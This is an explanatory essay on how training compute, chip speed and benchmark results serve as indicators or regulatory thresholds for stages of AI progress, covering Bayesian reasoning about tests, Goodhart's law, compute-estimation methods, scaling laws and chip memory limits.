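# Compute, Algorithmic Efficiency and Generalisation Tests as Gates Between Stages of AI Progress

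## What it means for an indicator to gate a stage

Forecasters, legislators and AI companies have to judge how far AI has advanced and when it will advance further. They cannot measure this directly, so they rely on *indicators*, which are measured quantities that people take as signs of progress, such as how much computation goes into a system, how fast chips are, how little computation a better method needs, and how systems score on tests. A *stage* is a period defined by what AI can do or by its effects on society, such as the years after AI can do all the work of a company's programmers. An indicator becomes a *gate* when someone chooses a value that AI must reach before they will expect the next stage, declare that it has begun, or permit it.

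The counting is usually the easy part. Gates go wrong in the link between the number and the stage.

### The quantities and the stages

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During *training*, a computer adjusts these parameters little by little as it works through data. *Inference* is using the trained model, for example to answer a question. Both use computation, or "compute", and inference uses more when the model reasons at length before answering.

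The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second, and people often confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, a figure that matters in European law, would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

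A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Some researchers prefer to measure a *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularised this measure.

The names of the stages are much looser. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the term has no standard operational definition, so writers supply their own. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including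 jobs that do not exist yet. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the less demanding term "high-level machine intelligence" for an AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. *Superintelligence* usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

A stage can also be defined without comparing AI to human ability. "Transformative AI" originally meant AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that some AI systems might change society that much without human-level cognitive abilities. The choice of definition matters because two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.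 Unless they settle on a definition, neither can show that a gate was misleading.

### Gates in forecasts and gates in rules

With a *forecasting gate*, the forecaster expects the later stage once the indicator reaches the value. For example, someone might expect AI to take over a company's coding once systems can reliably finish tasks that take a programmer several months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regards METR's time-horizon trend as the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. Forecasters can revise a gate quickly. The group cut a requirement in its forecast to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had impressed it.

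A *decision gate* is a threshold in a law or company policy that triggers a duty, a test or a restriction when it is reached. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties. A legislature can't revise such a threshold each time an impressive new model appears. Companies must also be able to calculate the number and outsiders must be able to check it, which excludes many of the indicators that interest forecasters.

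The same indicator can be used to decide when to examine a model and to predict when something dramatic will happen, and people get confused when they forget which use they are discussing. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP may be a sensible point to start asking questions about a model, even if it is useless for predicting a dramatic change.

### Inputs and outputs

Compute, chips and algorithms are *inputs* used to make a model, while test scores and time horizons are *outputs* that measure what the finished model can do.

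Inputs are easier to project. A company can estimate the training compute of a model before it trains the model, and it needs chips, power and money in place well ahead of time. Growth has also been steady. Heim and Koessler put the increase in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010, a rate that would give a thousandfold increase in five years if it held. Benchmark scores behave worse. They stop at 100%, and they can sit near zero for years and then climb within months, so a line through past scores says little about the distant future. (Time horizons have no ceiling of this kind, which is one reason forecasters like them.)

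Outputs are closer to what people care about than inputs such as compute, which affect risk and the economy only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting data; researchers call the observed regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk and greater economic effect. Some information is lost at each step because these relationships are only tendencies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one, because compute is further removed from risk. Better algorithms weaken the relationship further, since they let a later model do the same work with less training compute.

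Measures of AI outputs are also incomplete. Newman complained in early 2025 that researchers evaluated AI only on neatly packaged tasks with clear right answers, because those are the easiest to score. He thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it.

### Necessary, sufficient and merely correlated gates

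A gate is *necessary* if AI cannot reach the stage without passing the gate, and *sufficient* if passing it guarantees that the stage will follow. Most gates in use are neither, because the indicator is only correlated with the stage.

Cremer and Whittlestone propose looking for necessary gates by asking experts what current methods cannot do, turning each limitation into a milestone, and drawing arrows between milestones wherever progress on one allows progress on another. A milestone with many outgoing arrows allows a lot of later progress. A milestone that every route must pass through is a bottleneck, and a real bottleneck is a necessary gate. In a trial, they took the limitations that 25 interviewed experts had named on the way to high-level machine intelligence and picked out three candidates for early warnings, including "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it.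 They drew the arrows themselves, though, and call the map far from definitive. It is hard to show that no other route exists. For example, programmers found that a computer could play superb chess by searching through moves, although people had thought chess was a test of general reasoning.

How much should a gate change anyone's mind? Suppose a stage has a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and there is a test that AI systems pass in 90% of the cases where the stage is near and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. Out of 100 such cases:

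| | Systems pass | Systems fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage arrives within two years | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Stage does not arrive | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If systems pass, the stage is near in 18 of 66 cases, so the probability that it is near rises from 20% to about 27%. If they fail, it is near in 2 of 34 cases, so the probability falls to about 6%. A pass is impressive, but it changes the probability much less than a fail, which cuts it by more than two thirds.

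The asymmetry arises because systems would rarely fail the test when the stage is near, which makes it close to a necessary condition, but would also often pass it when the stage is far off. Making the test strictly necessary, so that systems pass in all 20 of the near cases, changes little. A fail then lowers the probability to zero, but a pass still raises it only to 29%. A test built as a necessary condition is therefore informative mostly when systems fail it. For the same reason, a record score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how systems cope with unfamiliar problems, may be only weak evidence that a stage is near.

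With a nearly sufficient test, by contrast, a pass changes the probability much more than a fail does. If systems pass in 30% of the near cases and 2% of the others, a pass raises the probability from 20% to 79%. A fail, which is the result nearly every time, lowers it only to 15%.

Forecasters have a measure for all this, the *value of information*: how much, on average, the answer to one question reduces uncertainty about another. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, score each change of belief with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability moves from p to p′, the score in bits is

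p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

In the first example, a pass provides 0.022 bits of information and a fail provides 0.117, more than five times as much. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is about 0.054 bits, so one test of this kind removes little of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty in a 20% forecast.

Several indicators together can provide stronger evidence than one. Newman's list included reasoning that works beyond mathematics and coding, wide use of AI agents on long tasks, and continued growth in spending on data centres. He argued that on a fast path to AGI, more or less all of them should show major progress by 2026, and that slow, unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. A simple calculation supports his argument. If systems passed three independent tests with the 90% and 60% pass rates, the probability would rise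 from 20% to 46%; if they failed all three, it would drop to 0.4%. Real indicators are not independent, because the same improvement in a model lifts many scores at once, so the probability would change less than this.

All of these percentages are judgements, because there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to count how often a test gave the right signal. The forecast depends heavily on the 60%. If systems would pass in 85% of the cases where the stage is not near, a pass moves the forecast only from 20% to 21%, and a fail lowers it only to 14%. Much of the disagreement over whether a benchmark result means anything is about this number, which the disputants rarely state.

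### False passes, false fails and Goodhart's law

A *false pass* occurs when AI has reached the gate but the stage it stands for has not arrived, and a *false fail* occurs when the stage has arrived but AI has not reached the gate. In the table, the 48 cases where systems pass and no stage follows are false passes, and the 2 near cases where systems fail are false fails.

False passes often come from shortcuts. If the indicator for machine creativity had been "the first published book written by a computer", it would have been met in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared under the name of a program called Racter. The book was a short collection of odd prose and verse, and it was interesting because of its authorship.

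False fails come from routes that the gate does not cover. A company may reach a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold assumes because its algorithms are better. It may also keep its best model to itself, in which case public tests would miss a stage that had already begun inside the company. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, two participants named companies holding models back for a research advantage as a milestone to watch for.

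Moving the gate trades one error for the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may catch too many models and a high one too few. Which error is worse depends on what the gate triggers. If it triggers paperwork and a closer look, catching a model unnecessarily does little harm, while missing one that should have been caught could do a lot, so a low threshold makes sense. That is roughly why both Heim and Koessler and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommend compute as a first filter, with better measures used to determine what a company must do. Cremer and Whittlestone reason the same way about early warnings and would rather put slightly too much effort into false alarms than miss a real one.

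Indicators also become less reliable as gates because people respond to them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described what happened when central banks adopted monetary measures as targets. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the relationship between inflation and the chosen measure then broke down in most cases. The popular wording of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. AI is unusually exposed to this problem because training a model already consists of optimising a numerical measure.

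*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished the year before:

- *Regressional*: a score reflects ability plus luck, so whoever selects the highest score selects some luck as well.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that held among ordinary systems breaks down for systems far outside that range, often without warning.
- *Causal*: the score and the ability moved together without the one producing the other, and raising the score leaves the ability where it was.
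- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims games the measure, as a company might by training a model on problems that closely resemble the test.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is huge. When huge gaps are not vanishingly rare, the highest scores can come mostly from the gap, and pursuing them can make things worse.

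When a law sets a compute threshold, a company may instead want to stay below it. Heim and Koessler consider such a threshold fairly hard to game, since a company that cuts its training compute will generally get a less capable model. A company could, however, lower its model's benchmark score without making the model less capable.

### What makes a good milestone

Forecasters want clear milestones, and Dai and colleagues say a good intermediate question is specific, resolvable and informative. For someone worried about an American recession, "Will investment in AI data centres plateau or contract in the next six months?" meets this standard. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague for anyone to say when it had come true. Good intermediate questions are hard to write. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models propose them for 293 forecasting questions, then measured how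 far betting-market prices moved when each proposed question was resolved. Even the best three, all leading models of early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing.

The milestone should also be hard to reach by a shortcut, which favours real work over exam-style tasks. When interviewers asked AI researchers what would change their minds about automated AI research, coding came up most often. Two of the suggested milestones would be hard to reach by a shortcut. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of correct code, and another suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive.

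The milestone should also come early enough to act on, which is in tension with the previous requirement. Proof from real work tends to arrive late. By the time companies have replaced a whole profession with AI, the warning is of little use to that profession. The compute figure is available before training starts, but it is the least informative about what the model will do. Cremer and Whittlestone's scheme assumes that governments and the public will have some time to prepare between a warning and the event it warns of. They concede that this time may be short, because one capability could lead to the next ones very quickly.

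## Measuring training compute

AI companies rarely announce how much computation they used to train a model, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, the guide to that database, describes two main methods. One counts the arithmetic operations that the training must have needed, and the other calculates how many the chips could have done in the time the training took.

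### Counting the arithmetic

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies numbers by the model's parameters and adds up the results, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. This *forward pass* produces the model's prediction of the next token. During training, the computer must also work out how much each parameter contributed to the error in that prediction. This *backward pass* takes about twice as much arithmetic, so it adds 4 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token:

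training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists the same figure for one of the models in Meta's Llama 3 family.

If a company trains a model on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice towards training compute. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those count. An outsider who knows the total number of parameters but not the share used for each token can greatly overestimate the compute.

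### Counting chip time

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that it had trained iGPT-L, an image model, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. Epoch takes the V100's peak speed as 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

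2,500 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The 30% is a guess. At 50%, the estimate would be about 1.35 × 10^22. The estimate also depends on the chip's peak speed, which varies with how many bits the chip uses for each number. Companies don't always report this. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch thinks this missing detail and a related one could change the estimate fourfold. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

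The same method works on leaked hardware figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. At one-third utilisation, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

When a company publishes enough detail, outsiders can check a compute estimate based on counting operations against one based on hardware and training time. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) discusses such agreement as a way to verify the training runs that companies declare under EU law. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, counting operations gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman) reports that Meta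 used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days, which is plausible. If Meta had claimed to finish in a week, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

### Which recent models have estimates

Leading companies now publish fewer training details, so often neither method is possible. Epoch AI then estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that corresponds to a closed model's scores. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

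These estimates also cannot show that compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores. Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses. Epoch does not apply the method to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on computation done after training.

Epoch's list from mid-2025 shows how uneven the evidence is:

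| Model | Company | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
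| o1, o3 | OpenAI | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

In its guide, Epoch AI says what its levels of confidence mean. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. That last range is enormous. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could mean anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, and the largest training runs take more than four years to grow that much. (Epoch's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 gives a narrower range, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.)

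Informed people disagree about how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates about three times as much as for GPT-4, while tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, treats it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI system architect who said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". The architect may have been counting better algorithms as well as raw computation, which would explain part of the gap.

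Public data on training compute is worse for 2026. That year Epoch AI still named Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There may well have been larger runs, but the leading companies don't publish enough about their closed models for outsiders to estimate the compute used. Estimating is easier when a company publishes the model itself, as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai usually do.

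### How fast training compute has grown

In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times, based on the five largest language models at any given time. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase is ten-thousandfold. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler cite.

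Estimates of how fast training compute grows depend on which models the analyst includes. In 2018 OpenAI researchers found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI leaves two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its frontier trend because they used most of their compute to simulate games and because these two systems alone would distort the trend.

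Most of the growth is money. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run by multiplying three things:

- Spending on the computers for the run grows about 3 times a year.
- Computing speed per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year.
- The length of the run grows about 1.13 times a year.

Multiplying these factors gives growth of about 4.4 times a year. Spending accounts for roughly three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting training compute largely means forecasting budgets.

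Run length has grown faster than this projection assumes. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. If run length stopped growing, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, though companies could make up the difference by using more chips. Epoch AI has also broken down past compute growth by hardware instead of spending, and found that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.41.

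A bigger problem with using the trend as a sign of progress is that it follows the largest models, which are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the training compute of the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to a factor of 56. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

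### Why compute became an indicator

People took compute seriously because of scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites two well-known papers for the link between compute and performance, one by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and one by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. In its simplest form, the law for a model's loss is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to real training runs. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute a company used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute, hence the name *power law*.

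The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute. This improvement is slow but predictable, so a company can train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. This works only if the company splits its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text.

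Loss predicts useful ability less reliably than compute predicts loss, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with whether the model can solve a hard problem. Within one family of models, benchmark scores still follow compute fairly well. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to improve between them. tmychow used those models to estimate how scores rise with compute and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. That calculation assumes the tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4. If Epoch's lower figure is right, GPT-4.5 did even better for its compute.

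GPT-4.5 kept up with the scaling trend, but many people thought it was a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Coding is one of the most valuable things a model can do.

Some safety planning relies on the general link between compute and capabilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as compute grow gradually. This assumption is modest because it allows for very fast progress if the inputs grow fast, and it doesn't require anyone to know which capabilities a given amount of compute will produce.

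### Where the link loosens

Companies train models in two phases. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, the company refines it, for example to follow instructions. When pre-training used 90–99% of the compute, total training compute was a reasonable guide to how good a model would be.

*Reasoning training* changed this. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by applying reasoning training to GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's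 pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

This comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1-high started from or how much compute it took. The scores also combine the effects of training o1-high to reason and letting it reason for longer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence for the effect of training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reasoning training. However, that training used a substantial amount of compute, about a fifth as much as pre-training.

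Longer reasoning uses inference compute, which isn't counted in training compute. Producing a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about forty times as much. Its training compute is the same in both cases, even if the model only answers correctly after reasoning. Tools can also raise scores without changing training compute. Epoch found that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them.

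*Distillation* also weakens the link between training compute and performance. A company trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. If an analyst counts only the student's own training, the student will seem to perform surprisingly well for its compute.

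Companies also use AI models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch leaves this compute out of its estimates, along with the compute used by the *reward models* that grade a model's answers during reasoning training. Even if the estimates included all of it, they would not reliably indicate a model's ability, because nobody yet knows how much each use of compute contributes or how the uses interact.

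The overall pace of progress fits this account. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning training, the rise is 6 points a year.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Anyone who had used 10^27 FLOP as the gate for a model of that quality would have wrongly concluded that AI had not yet reached it.

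Epoch estimates that reasoning methods let a company cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, a company that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

According to Epoch, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reasoning training on a model that large would have needed more experiments and more training problems, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. OpenAI chose instead to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

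The saving applies only to the final training run. Once experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending, with wide margins of error, but they suggest that the usual measure, which counts only the final run, misses most of the compute used to develop a model.

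### The reply that large training runs still matter

Defenders of compute as an indicator can point out that reasoning training needs a strong pre-trained model and distillation needs a strong teacher. Both require a large training run first, but an analyst who looks at one model at a time may miss the compute used in that earlier run.

Reasoning training also used little compute mainly because it was new. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and after that every further increase would be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch therefore expected this growth to slow within about a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use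 more training compute than GPT-4.5.

A shortage of chips may also explain part of the pause. Transformer reported You's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably many more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for everything it did. He didn't expect a pre-training run of that size before 2027. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that notably larger models had already returned in late 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but this is speculation, since both companies keep such figures private.

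The reply is convincing about what the frontier requires, but it does not show that a large training run is enough. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI therefore suggests using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, rather than to predict exactly how capable they will be. Even for that, an analyst would have to trace a distilled model to its teacher, whose training compute may also be secret.

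## Chip speed, memory bandwidth and the size of clusters

Estimates of compute from chip time and most projections of what future data centres will be able to train start with a chip's peak speed. How close a chip gets to that peak depends on the job. When a chip generates text for one person, its memory speed matters far more than its arithmetic speed.

### Why the peak overstates useful speed

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. With fewer bits the chip can do more calculations per second, usually at the cost of larger rounding errors. Rubin, Nvidia's leading chip of 2026, shows how much the choice matters. These are Nvidia's own figures for one chip:

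| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 |
| 4-bit, for training | 35 × 10^15 |
| 4-bit, for inference | 50 × 10^15 |

The last figure, the headline one, is 12.5 times the first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives it as five times the speed of Blackwell, the previous generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) puts Nvidia's claimed gain over the newest Blackwell systems at 1.6 to 5 times.

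Switching to 4-bit numbers gets less than 12.5 times as much work done, because some steps in a model need more precision and companies have been slow to adopt 4-bit training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, published by the Washington think tank IFP in December 2025, found no evidence that any leading company was using 4-bit arithmetic to train large models at scale. Older chips can also get part of the benefit. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, cannot calculate in 4 bits, but it can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8.

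The number format can change a comparison between countries. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 when measured at 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much when measured at 4-bit speed.

Nvidia claimed in its marketing that Blackwell was 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. IFP traced this figure to favourable assumptions. Blackwell ran a 4-bit model while the H200 ran an 8-bit one, and Blackwell had a larger and faster network. The comparison was also per chip, although the H200 is cheaper. IFP estimated that, per dollar, the two were nearly equal for many inference jobs, while Blackwell was up to five times better on the inference jobs that suited it best and 1.5 times better in training.

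*Sparsity* also inflates the quoted peak. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers may quote the speed reached when the zeros fall in a convenient pattern. Nvidia's usual scheme needs two zeros in every group of four parameters and doubles the quoted speed, but a model without that pattern gets none of the increase. Lockwood labels Nvidia's 4-bit total for a system of 576 Rubin chips as sparse. That total works out at 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is not comparable with a figure for ordinary, "dense" arithmetic.

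Low utilisation reduces the useful speed further, and even a busy chip may be redoing earlier calculations. To save memory, engineers sometimes discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this can cut memory use up to fivefold for 20% more compute. This is often worthwhile, but the extra FLOP don't improve the model.

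### The roofline model

Engineers use the *roofline model* to work out how fast a chip can run a particular job:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte, or *arithmetic intensity*, is the number of FLOP the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. When a job does little arithmetic on each byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives, whereas a job that does a lot is limited by how fast those units can compute.

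Rubin has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes (22 × 10^12 bytes) per second and a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The two limits are equal at

(4 × 10^15) ÷ (22 × 10^12) ≈ 182 operations per byte.

A job with 50 operations per byte can therefore run at no more than 22 × 10^12 × 50 = 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 28% of the 16-bit peak and 2% of the 4-bit headline figure. Storing the numbers in half as many bits would double the operations per byte, and so double the speed, entirely because the chip would move less data. Older chips that cannot do 4-bit arithmetic therefore still benefit from 4-bit storage.

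Nvidia raised Rubin's memory bandwidth without changing the headline figure, its 4-bit speed. Lockwood recorded an early specification with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a full-rack 4-bit speed of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The later design has 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so jobs that depend on memory could run 69% faster.

### Generating text for one user and for many

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters that the model uses. This puts a ceiling on speed:

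tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 3.35 × 10^12 ÷ (70 × 10^9) ≈ 48 tokens per second for one user. Each parameter needs 2 FLOP per token, so the chip performs about 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or a third of one per cent of its 8-bit peak, and doubling that peak would not speed up generation.

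Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel processor with two small, older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2. Both models needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 has to read its parameters again for every token it generates. Today's chatbots are far bigger than GPT-2 and still generate text this way.

*Batching* is the main remedy. If the chip generates the next token for many users together, it reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Ten users need ten times the arithmetic but no extra reading, so total output rises tenfold and each user still gets up to 48 tokens per second. On an H100, this continues until there are roughly 300 users, when the arithmetic units become the limit. A provider can therefore make good use of fast arithmetic if it has many simultaneous customers, but it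 can't use it to speed up generation for a single customer.

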